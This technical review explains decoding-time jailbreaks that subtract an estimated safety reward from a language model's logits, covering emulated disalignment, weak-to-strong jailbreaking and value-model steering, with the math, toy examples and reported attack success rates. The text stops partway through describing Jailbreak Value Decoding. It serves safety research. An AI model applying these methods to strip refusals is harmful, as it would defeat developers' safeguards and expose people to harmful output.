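# Decoding-time attacks that subtract a safety reward from a language model's logits, compared with adversarial suffixes

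## Refusals, next-token probabilities and where an attacker can intervene

A jailbreak is a technique that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it would normally refuse. Most jailbreaks change the prompt. The attacker rewords the request, puts it in a story, or adds an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an optimisation program found by testing candidates against a model. Decoding-time attacks instead change the last step of text generation, where software uses the model's scores to choose the next word. The attacker estimates how strongly safety training favours each candidate word and subtracts that estimate from the word's score. The prompt and the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, stay the same.

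Researchers described several attacks of this kind in 2024. The arithmetic was older: other researchers had developed it to make machine-written text less offensive.

### From logits to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score with no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

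$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

$z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A response of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

In an invented example, a model with a three-token vocabulary receives a request it ought to refuse. The logits for the first token of its response are 5 for "Sorry", 2 for "Here" and 1 for "The", which softmax converts to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Each unit of difference multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 2.7, so a lead of three units gives odds of about 20 to 1. Fairly small changes to the logits can therefore change which token is most likely, even when the choice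 looks settled.

Refusal also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model in the example always refuses. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one response in sixteen will open with something other than "Sorry". Top-k sampling does the same after discarding all but the k most probable tokens. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before softmax; at a temperature of 2, the probability of "Sorry" drops from 93.6% to 73.6%. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that in safety-trained models, a high temperature moves probability from refusals to other responses, even on prompts that the models refuse under greedy decoding.

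Whether a model refuses depends partly on the decoding rule. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) defines the problem as deciding whether a given model, prompt and decoding strategy together produce a response that a judge rates harmful with at least some stated likelihood. Deciding this exactly is hard because, with ten candidates at each step, a response of n tokens can take $10^n$ paths. Seemingly minor changes to the decoding settings sharply altered how vulnerable a model was.

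### What safety training changes

A base model is a language model before safety training. It may already follow instructions, but nobody has taught it to turn any down. Developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and the result is an aligned model. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and training pushes the language model towards responses with a high reward. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the standard objective:

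$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Developers include the penalty to keep the language fluent and stop training from exploiting mistakes in the reward.

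The penalty also explains why responses other than refusal remain possible. The ideal solution to this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Because that factor is positive for any finite reward, a harmful answer that the starting model could have given becomes less likely, perhaps much less, but its probability never reaches zero.

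Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so the point has to be checked by measurement. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Safety Response Boundary of Large Language Models*, examined Llama-2-chat 7B, an aligned model Meta released in 2023. When its preferred response opened with a refusal, a compliant opening was among its top eleven candidates. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, compared aligned Llama 2 models with a version they had fine-tuned to comply. The two kinds of model shared more than half of their ten top-ranked tokens, and the overlap grew as the response got longer. In the tests for *SafeDecoding* (2024), refusals also kept some probability while a jailbreak prompt was succeeding, although the harmful continuation was more probable.

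These measurements come from the older Llama 2 generation of models. The 2026 temperature results suggest that newer models' output distributions still include both kinds of response, since raising the sampling temperature could not produce answers that were not already in the distribution.

### Four places to intervene

An attacker can act on the prompt, the weights, the internal activations or the decoding step. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between its input and its logits.

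| Place | What the attacker changes | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that the model reads | Text in, text out |
| Weights | The model itself, through further training | The weights, or a hosted fine-tuning service |
| Activations | Intermediate results while the model runs | The weights, on a machine the attacker controls |
| Decoding step | The logits, or the rule that picks a token | Probabilities for the leading tokens, and control over which token comes next |

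Ordinary chatbot users have text-only access, which is enough to deliver any prompt attack, though finding the prompt may require more access. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the standard search for adversarial suffixes, uses gradients, which can't be computed without a model's weights. Attackers get around this by running the search on downloadable models and sending the resulting suffix to a closed one. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) orders the more invasive attacks by depth, from using gradients to write prompts, to using output probabilities to steer decoding, to retraining. Retraining has the most lasting effect because the model stays altered for every later request. The survey also covers attacks on activations, which shift the internal representation of a request away from a direction associated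 with refusal.

The decoding step sits between these extremes. The attack in *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) needs the full distribution over the vocabulary from two models that share that vocabulary, but it does not change their weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full logits. A company that hosts a closed model may release the log-probabilities of a few top tokens, or none. Zhao and colleagues argue that their attack would also work with partial logits, but they tested it only on open models. An attacker also has to replace the model's chosen token at each step and have the model continue from the replacement, which an interface that returns only finished answers does not allow.

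Someone who holds the weights could use any of the four routes, including retraining. Attacking at the decoding step spares them from training a very large model, which is the reason Zhao and colleagues give for choosing it.

### Counting successes

Papers on jailbreaks report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which a judge decides that the attack worked. Because test sets contain hundreds or thousands of requests, the judge is usually another language model that reads each request and response. Wang and colleagues used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to decide whether a response gave concrete guidance, and then had people check its decisions. Zhao and colleagues added harmfulness scores from a reward model and from GPT-4, and ratings from paid crowd workers.

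An attack can prevent a refusal and still fail. Wang and colleagues counted a response that agreed to help but gave no details as a failure, and they tracked refusals separately. In one of their prompt formats, the attack cut the refusal rate of Llama-2-chat 7B from 99.1% to 86.5% but raised the attack success rate (ASR) only from 0.9% to 1.1%. The judge's errors also affect the ASR, so figures from papers that use different judges are only loosely comparable.

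### Steering began as a safety tool

Before 2021, one way to steer a model without retraining it was to edit its activations, using gradients from a toxicity classifier. This was slow. When Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, included such a method among their baselines, the expense limited them to a tenth of their test prompts. Their own method worked on the logits alone. They trained one small model on inoffensive comments, the expert, and another on toxic comments, the anti-expert, and combined the logits of both with those of the large model:

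$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

The large model's logits are $z$, the expert's are $z^{+}$ and the anti-expert's are $z^{-}$. Tokens that are more likely under the expert than under the anti-expert get a boost, and the steering strength $\alpha$ controls its size. Liu and colleagues drew 25 continuations from GPT-2 for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52% to about 13%, but made the text somewhat less fluent.

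They also steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which at the time returned only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step. The same measure of toxicity fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. This is good evidence that partial access is enough for steering, at least when the desired token is already among the top candidates.

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, replaced the pair of models with a single reward model. It scores the text so far with each of the leading candidate tokens appended, and the method adds a multiple of each score to that token's logit. They trained the reward model to score unfinished text as well as finished text, because each token must be chosen before the rest of the text exists. With a small reward model and a language model of 65 billion parameters, the method added about 3% to the computation.

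*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) widened the target from toxicity to human preferences in general. Its reward model was trained on people's choices between more and less helpful and harmless responses. Adding the reward model's weighted score at each token raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. That figure overstates the improvement because the same reward model both steered and scored the responses. In a more independent check, GPT-4 rated the steered response better or tied in 64.33% of comparisons. Raising the weight too far made the text less coherent and eventually lowered even the reward.

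By 2026, researchers in this area were studying jailbreaks directly. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested several reward-guided methods on an aligned 8-billion-parameter Llama model under a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the response. The ASR was 54.0% with ordinary decoding, 43.1% with ARGS and 26.2% with Lin and Zhang's own method. Their method uses the reward model's gradients to choose tokens, which it inserts at points where the language model is uncertain. On a smaller model with a weaker reward model, ARGS lowered the ASR only from 67.8% to 64.8%. Reward guidance helps, but the reward model and the language model may limit how much.

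### Reversing the sign

An attacker can use the same arithmetic. Liu and colleagues had already run it in both directions on a harmless task, controlling whether text sounds positive or negative. From neutral prompts, GPT-2 produced positive continuations about half the time. Adding the difference between the two helpers raised that share to 94%, and subtracting it at equal strength lowered the share to 4%.

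A decoding-time attack does this with safety. Let $\hat r(v)$ be an estimate of the safety reward for continuing with token $v$, meaning a number that is higher for responses that safety training favours. The attacks share one form:

$$z'_v = z_v - \alpha\,\hat r(v)$$

The new logit is the old logit minus α times the estimated safety reward. This subtraction multiplies each token's probability by $e^{-\alpha \hat r(v)}$, and softmax rescales the results to sum to 1.

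In the earlier example, the tokens "Sorry", "Here" and "The" had logits of 5, 2 and 1. If their estimated safety rewards are +2, −2 and −1, subtracting those rewards with a weight α of 0.5 changes the logits to 4, 3 and 1.5, and "Sorry" is still the most likely token, at 69%. Once α passes 0.75, "Here" has the highest logit, so even greedy decoding picks it and the model starts to comply. At α = 1 the logits are 3, 4 and 2, and "Here" has a probability of 66.5%. If a defender instead added the same rewards at α = 1, the probability of "Sorry" would rise to 99.8%.

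The example assumes that the estimate is right. Errors in $\hat r$ pass through the same exponential as the signal, a weakness that *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out in the defensive version. A large α can also ruin the text. On some requests, Wang and colleagues saw the output become unreadable before it became harmful. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on where the attacker gets $\hat r$, and published attacks use three sources.

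Zhou and colleagues used the difference in log-probabilities between a large base model and its aligned version as the reward. They started from the base model's logits, whereas the other attacks usually start from those of the target model, the aligned model whose refusals the attacker wants to bypass. Wang and colleagues trained a value model, which takes an unfinished response and predicts the score the finished one will get. Their model predicts harm, so adding its output amounts to subtracting safety. Zhao and colleagues used two small models, one aligned and one without refusals, and applied the difference between them to a much larger target. Another variant, which Zhou and colleagues included as a baseline, needs no second model. The attacker runs the same model on the request under two contrasting system prompts and uses the difference between the two sets of logits to estimate the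 reward.

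## Deriving a safety reward from two models and subtracting it

Emulated disalignment gets its safety reward from two models that developers often release together, a base model and the aligned model they built from it. If the safety training followed the usual objective, the change it made to a response's likelihood measures how strongly it favoured or disfavoured that response. An attacker who can compute these changes can reverse them, and can then push further in the same direction, beyond the base model.

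### The reward behind a change in probability

For a single prompt, the standard alignment objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, rearranges like this:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

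The sum runs over every possible response $y$, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. Training can affect only the last term in the first line. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$.

Now suppose the aligned model is that best possible model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

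$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log \pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it, so it drops out of any comparison between responses. What remains is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y|x)$$

The safety reward is positive for responses that alignment made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. To compute it for a finished response, an attacker adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens under each model, then subtracts the unaligned model's total from the aligned model's. This doesn't require access to the developer's own reward model.

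Many aligned models never went through reinforcement learning. Vicuna, for instance, learned by imitating people's conversations with ChatGPT. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out that the algebra still applies, because any fine-tuned model is the exact solution to a KL-penalised problem in which the reward is its own implicit reward. This is true by construction, so it doesn't establish what the reward measures. Fine-tuning changes tone, format, length and helpfulness as well as refusals, and the difference in log-probability includes all of these changes.

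Zhou and colleagues checked whether the implicit reward tracks safety, using harmful queries from an Anthropic dataset that pairs each query with a preferred, safer response and a rejected, more harmful one. Across their model families, the safer responses got higher implicit rewards. Their plots cover only the lowest 15% of rewards, so they mainly show that the responses that alignment penalised most tend to be harmful. They are weaker evidence of how well the reward ranks an ordinary pair.

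There is also a theoretical reason to expect some separation. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that two common alignment losses, at their optimum, measure a distance between the distributions of preferred and dispreferred responses. Both losses use the same difference in log-probability. In the training data, the preferred response to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal. For harmless prompts, both responses are typically helpful, but one is better. The implicit reward should then mostly measure refusal on harmful prompts and quality on harmless ones, so subtracting it should make the model comply with harmful prompts and answer harmless ones badly.

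### Reversing the reward

Zhou and colleagues next wrote down the training problem for a model that minimises the implicit reward while staying close to the base model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\alpha\,\hat r(x,y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}})$$

This has the same form as the original objective, with $-\alpha\hat r$ in place of $r/\beta$, so it has the same kind of solution:

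$$\pi_{\mathrm{dis}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y|x)\, e^{-\alpha \hat r(x,y)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y|x)^{1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y|x)^{\alpha}}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled to sum to one. The solution uses only probabilities from the two existing models, so the attacker can skip the training, which is why the method's name includes "emulated".

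The steering strength α is the multiple of the implicit reward that the attack subtracts from $\log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}$. The relation to refusals is easier to see if we start from the aligned model. Subtracting the reward once from $\log \pi_{\mathrm{align}}$ removes the effect of alignment and leaves $\log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}$. The attack subtracts it $1+\alpha$ times, which moves past the base model by α times the reward.

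In an invented example, the first token can be "Sorry", "Here" or "The". The base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, and the aligned model gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Each token's implicit reward is the natural logarithm of its aligned probability divided by its base probability, which is about +1.50 for "Sorry", −2.48 for "Here" and −1.39 for "The". At α = 0.5, the unnormalized weight for "Sorry" is 0.20 × (0.20/0.90)^0.5, or 0.094, and the weights for "Here" and "The" are 2.078 and 0.400. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.573, gives probabilities of about 0.037 for "Sorry", 0.808 for "Here" and 0.155 for "The".

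| Times the reward is subtracted from the aligned model | α | "Sorry" | "Here" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (aligned model) | – | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | – | 60.8% | 24.8% | 14.3% |
| 1 (base model) | 0 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.7% | 80.8% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6% | 89.5% | 9.9% |

Reducing the probability of "Sorry" from 90% to 20% only restores the base model's probability. Reducing it further, to about 4%, produces a distribution that neither model had. "The" also ends up below its base probability, even though alignment had suppressed it, because alignment cut "Here" twelvefold and "The" only fourfold.

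Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used the same arithmetic to help developers choose how strongly to align a model. They multiply the aligned model's logits by λ and the starting model's by 1 − λ, then add the results. A λ of 1 gives the aligned model, 0 gives the starting model, and anything above 1 imitates stronger alignment. They used values of zero and above, while emulated disalignment uses the same formula with λ set to −α.

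### Why whole responses and single tokens give different answers

So far $y$ has been a complete response, and at that level the solution is exact. Nobody can sample from it directly, though, because rescaling would mean adding up the weights of every possible response. Zhou and colleagues borrowed a shortcut from Mitchell and colleagues and applied the formula to one token at a time:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha}}$$

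Here $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Each step needs only the two models' probabilities for the next token, but repeating it does not generate whole responses with the right probabilities, because the token-by-token version rescales at every step and the total it divides by depends on the text so far. It matches the whole-response version only if these totals multiply to the same number for every response, which in general they don't. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof of the mismatch for power sampling, which raises a model's probabilities for whole responses to some power to improve its reasoning.

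Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, worked out what the local version of power sampling leaves out. To get the right probability for a token, one multiplies its local weight by a factor that covers everything that could come after it. The same algebra gives the missing factor for the reversed distribution:

$$F(y_t) = \sum_{c} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(c \mid x, y_{\le t})^{1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(c \mid x, y_{\le t})^{\alpha}}$$

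The sum runs over all completions $c$ that could follow the token. If the base and aligned models assign the same probability to every completion, $F$ equals 1. The more their probabilities differ, the larger $F$ gets. At the last token, there is nothing left to complete, so the local and exact versions are the same.

Suppose the two models in the example agree on everything after "Sorry" and "Here" but disagree after "The", which could begin either a set of instructions or an explanation of why the request is unacceptable. Say that after "The" the base model complies 90% of the time and the aligned model 10%. At α = 0.5, $F$ is 1 for "Sorry" and "Here" and about 2.73 for "The". The correct probability of "The" is then 33.5%, more than double the 15.5% that the local formula gives. In this small case the error hardly affects whether the model refuses, since the local version ends in compliance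 about 96% of the time and the exact one about 97%. The error does change how often the response starts with "The", and a long response involves hundreds of such choices.

A result from reinforcement learning gives another view of the gap. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that for an ideally trained model the local difference in log-probability has two parts:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v \mid s)} = r(s,v) + V(s,v) - V(s)$$

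Here $s$ is the text so far and $v$ is the next token. $V(s)$ is the value of the unfinished text, roughly the expected future reward under the aligned model minus the KL penalty, and $V(s,v)$ is the value after adding $v$. Ordinary alignment training gives a reward only when the response is finished. Until then $r(s,v)$ is zero, so the difference in log-probability comes entirely from the change in value. This is why a first token such as "Sorry" can have a large implicit reward before the model has written the rest of its refusal.

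However, the value is a forecast for a model that optimizes the original reward. Reversing the reward properly would require a forecast for a model that optimizes the opposite reward, and flipping the sign of the original forecast does not produce one. An opening like "The" can lead to a good refusal or to full compliance, so it has good prospects under either reward, which the local formula does not account for. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) describes the general problem that a method that looks only one token ahead can choose a promising start that leads to a poor result.

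The practical effect of this is less clear. Liu, Guo and colleagues compared their token-by-token mixtures with models retrained at the corresponding strengths, and the two did about equally well at summarising Reddit posts, even for λ well above 1. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) combined several small models that they had trained on different rewards. For rewards that were mixtures of the originals, the combination recovered most of the gain from real training, and its error was often no larger than the difference between two training runs. They too state that the token-level formula is not always identical to the exact one. Both results are encouraging for the approximation, but neither study tried to reverse a safety reward.

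Correcting the approximation takes a lot of computation. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) approached the exact distribution for power sampling by rewriting parts of a response many times, which Ji and colleagues put at about 8.8 times the computation of ordinary sampling. They instead estimated the missing factor by generating trial continuations for each leading token, which cut the delay more than tenfold. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), samplers of this kind still miss the exact distribution with realistic amounts of computation. A trained value model can also supply the missing forecast.

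### Results on four model families

Zhou and colleagues tested the local formula on pairs of 2023 models with about 7 billion parameters from the Llama-1, Llama-2, Mistral and Alpaca families. They drew 200 harmful and 200 safe queries from each of three datasets: Anthropic's dataset, ToxicChat (which contains real user conversations), and a set that OpenAI built to evaluate content moderation. They repeated the sampling with five random seeds. They scored the output automatically, using OpenAI's moderation tool on the response alone and Llama Guard on the response together with the query.

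Four model families, three datasets, two types of query and two judges make 48 comparisons. Emulated disalignment had the highest harmful rate, meaning the share of responses that a judge flagged, in 43 of them. All five exceptions involved responses to harmful queries, scored by the moderation tool. The attack ranked first in every comparison scored by Llama Guard, which could assess whether a response was relevant to the request.

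The table gives harmful rates averaged over all the queries and both judges. In the first two columns, the only intervention was a system prompt telling the model to behave maliciously. The third column is the two-prompt baseline, which contrasts a malicious prompt with a benign one and does not use the aligned model. The attack in the last column also used the malicious prompt for the base model.

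| Family | Aligned model | Base model | Base model, two prompts | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama-2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack "doubles the harmfulness of pre-trained models", but only Alpaca's rate doubled. The other three rose by factors of 1.6 to 1.8. However, they used one value of α per model family and did little to tune it, so an attacker who tuned it more carefully might do better.

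These averages give harmful and safe queries equal weight, and the safe ones account for much of the proportional increase. The results for harmful queries alone are closer to measuring what a jailbreak is supposed to achieve. On those queries, Llama Guard's average over the three datasets rose from 39.1% to 53.3% for Llama-2 and from 51.9% to 77.6% for Alpaca. Across the four model families, the proportional increase over the base model was between about a third and a half.

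In theory, reversing the reward on safe queries should mostly make answers less helpful. But on Anthropic's safe queries, the share of Alpaca's answers that Llama Guard flagged as harmful rose from 4.2% to 62.2%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the malicious system prompt, which leads the base model to produce a few harmful words early on. Both models then read those words as part of their input, so from that point they are in effect dealing with a harmful query. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the prompt and the subtraction both contribute to the results, and the averages do not separate their effects.

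### Stronger alignment and larger α

To see how the strength of alignment affects the attack, Zhou and colleagues trained their own models on Anthropic's preference data. They made one base model and aligned it at seven strengths, the strongest 64 times the weakest. They also trained a matching series on the reversed preferences, a method they called direct disalignment. Then they applied the token-by-token attack to every aligned model at several values of α and scored all the responses with a reward model.

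Over most of the range, the safer the aligned model was, the more harmful its reversed version became. The attack also produced more harmful responses than direct disalignment, even at α = 1. This is surprising because the attack is supposed to approximate the result of that training, but the training also only approximates the ideal solution and need not come closer to it than the attack does. The reward model used to score harm learned from the same preferences that had shaped the aligned models, so its scores measured harm along the direction that the attack reverses. A judge with other standards might have found a smaller effect.

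The pattern did not hold at the strongest alignment, where the attack did much worse than direct disalignment. An α above 1 widened the gap. The attack's responses were often very short, which left little room for harmful content. Zhou and colleagues suspect that pushing this far requires planning across a whole response, which the local formula can't do.

In the released models, too, the harmful rate rose with α only up to a point and then fell. Zhou and colleagues compare this to reward over-optimisation in ordinary training, where a model's score on an imperfect reward keeps rising while the quality the reward was meant to measure gets worse. In the attack, α magnifies errors that can be especially large for rare tokens.

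Suppose the three-token example also included a meaningless fragment of text, with a probability of 0.1% under the base model and 0.001% under the aligned model, a difference that could easily be noise. The fragment would get only about 0.4% of the reversed distribution at α = 0.5, but about 10% at α = 2 and 89% at α = 4, even though the base model would almost never write it. Its share grows because increasing α amplifies larger ratios more, and the ratio between its two probabilities is 100 to 1, compared with 12 to 1 for "Here".

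This arithmetic explains how output can become incoherent, but it may not explain every failure, such as the short responses. Mitchell and colleagues, who were trying to make models more helpful, reported that filtering out noisy changes to token probabilities helped somewhat. Pushing too far in the safe direction can also garble output, as when Liu, Guo and colleagues set λ far above 1 and got a refusal with words run together.

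### Does alignment backfire?

The full title of the paper on emulated disalignment warns that safety alignment "may backfire". Its introduction argues that the more effort is spent on alignment, the greater the potential harm if someone reverses it, but the experiments support a narrower claim.

Most importantly, the attack starts from a model that already complies with harmful requests. With a malicious system prompt, the Llama-2 base model had an average harmful rate of 21.3%, against 2.1% for the aligned version. Anyone who can run the attack can also run the base model alone, which avoids the refusals without any subtraction. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their method as a way to make base models more harmful, not only to get round an aligned model's refusals.

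Part of that extra harm doesn't depend on alignment either. Contrasting two prompts on the base model alone raised the harmful rate in all four families, and for Alpaca it accounted for two thirds of the total gain. Using the aligned model added another 5.6 percentage points for Llama-1, 9.0 for Llama-2 and 10.1 each for Mistral and Alpaca. Zhou and colleagues tried to close this gap by adding examples of safe answers to the benign prompt, but it didn't work, so the aligned model evidently contains information that helps the attacker. These 6 to 10 points are the best available measure of how much alignment backfires in released models, and they have to be weighed against the much lower harmful rates of aligned models in ordinary use.

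The claim that safer models become more dangerous when reversed also depends on holding α fixed. Substituting the original reward into the reversed distribution gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{dis}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y|x)\, e^{-(\alpha/\beta)\, r(x,y)}$$

In the ideal case, only the ratio α/β matters. If a developer doubles the strength of alignment by halving β, an attacker who halves α gets the same distribution as before. An attacker facing a weakly aligned model can compensate with a larger α. Stronger alignment towards the same reward therefore doesn't let the attacker produce any new distribution. The synthetic test is consistent with this, since the most strongly aligned models needed a smaller α. Real models could still differ if stronger training makes the implicit reward a more accurate guide to harm, but the experiment did not separate accuracy from scale.

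Training a model to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts more clearly may involve a trade-off. Haldar and colleagues found that aligned models whose internal representations separated the two more clearly were harder to jailbreak through the prompt. Such training could also make the implicit reward more accurate, and so more useful to someone who subtracts it. No experiment described here tests that possibility, and blurring the distinction to avoid it would have a serious drawback, because it would weaken the model's defences against ordinary prompts.

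The two models must share a vocabulary, but the aligned model does not have to be derived from the base model. Zhou and colleagues tried all nine pairings of a base model and an aligned model from Llama-1, Llama-2 and Alpaca, which share a vocabulary. Every pairing was more harmful than its base model alone. Llama-1's base model was slightly more harmful when paired with Llama-2's aligned model (33.5%) than with its own (32.0%).

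The two models may not always need to share a vocabulary. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) combines models with different vocabularies by converting their predictions into probabilities for the next byte. That work concerns combining models in general, so it is an open question whether the conversion preserves a safety reward. If it does, a developer who withholds a base model would have to consider every comparable base model that others have released. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking also avoids needing the target's own base model, by taking the reward from a pair of much smaller models.

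## Steering with a separately trained value model

An attacker who has no base model to compare with the target can instead train a model to predict how harmful a response will be. Existing reward models and safety classifiers score harm, but developers mostly build them for finished responses. Steering needs a score at every token, before the response is complete.

### Why scores for finished responses mislead

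A typical reward model learns from pairs of finished responses in which people preferred one to the other. Training widens the gap between the two scores but does not constrain the scores of partial responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on full responses may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones. Such a model could rank every finished pair correctly and still give a high score to an opening that usually leads to a bad response.

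One remedy is to cut both responses short and keep the label, so that the opening of the preferred response counts as the better one. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) objects that a dataset usually contains only one or a few continuations of each opening. The label then reflects one continuation, which may be unusual for that opening.

In practice, the scores of partial responses are informative, but they are least reliable at the start. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) divided responses to 50 prompts into blocks of tokens and compared a reward model's running score with its final one. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), safety classifiers that had read 30% of a response reached about 85–95% of their full-response score on a standard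 measure of detection quality.

Training on partial responses raised the share of harmful responses that *SentGuard* (2026) detected by the end of the first sentence from 53.9% to 83.5% on one test set, but only from 49.9% to 54.6% on another. Steering is also harder than detection, because it has to compare candidates that differ by a single token, often the first in the response, rather than separate harmful responses from harmless ones.

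Another solution is to finish the response and score the result. The search in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* generates several continuations of each unfinished response, has a judge grade them, and averages the grades. It uses grades because a yes-or-no verdict provides little information about a response that is not yet harmful but may become so. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search found a harmful response for 24.2% of prompts, compared with 11.7% for random sampling that processed the same number of tokens. On Vicuna, the search succeeded for 95.3% of prompts, compared with 91.4% for random sampling.

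Writing all those continuations is slow, and the search allowed ten minutes per prompt. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) timed an earlier attack, LINT, which repeatedly resamples parts of a response and keeps the version that a separate model scores as most harmful. LINT took 99.7 seconds per response, compared with 2.3 seconds for emulated disalignment.

### Learning to predict the final score

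A value model replaces the trial continuations with one prediction. If $C(y)$ is the harm score of a finished response, the value of an unfinished text $s$ is the average final score of the responses that could grow out of it:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,C(y) \mid y \text{ begins with } s\,]$$

Suppose that 30% of the responses that begin with "The" go on to give harmful instructions, which score 1, and the rest explain why the request is unacceptable, which scores 0. The value of "The" is then 0.3. A classifier that reads only "The" would rate it harmless, but a value model has learned how often responses that begin with it turn out to be harmful.

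The simplest way to train such a model is to label every prefix of a response with the score that the whole response received. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) includes a method of this kind, and found that it worked best on responses that the model being steered had written itself. Temporal-difference learning uses the value model's own later predictions as well. It compares the prediction at each prefix with the prediction one token later and moves the earlier one towards the later one:

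$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how far each prediction moves. At the last token, the real score $C$ replaces $V(s_{t+1})$, which brings information about the outcome into training.

For example, suppose a response has two prefixes, with predicted harm of 0.2 and then 0.3, and a final score of 1. With a step size of one half, the first pass raises the later prediction to 0.65 but the earlier one only to 0.25. The second pass moves the earlier prediction halfway towards 0.65, to 0.45. Repeated passes thus spread the final score's influence to earlier prefixes. Wang and colleagues used TD(λ), a common variant that blends predictions from several steps ahead so that the final score affects predictions at early tokens sooner.

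### Jailbreak Value Decoding

Wang and colleagues call their attack Jailbreak Value Decoding. At each step the target model proposes its most likely next tokens. The value model reads the text so far with each candidate appended and predicts the harm of the finished response. The attack subtracts the average prediction across the candidates, multiplies the remainder by the steering strength, and adds the result to the candidate's logit:

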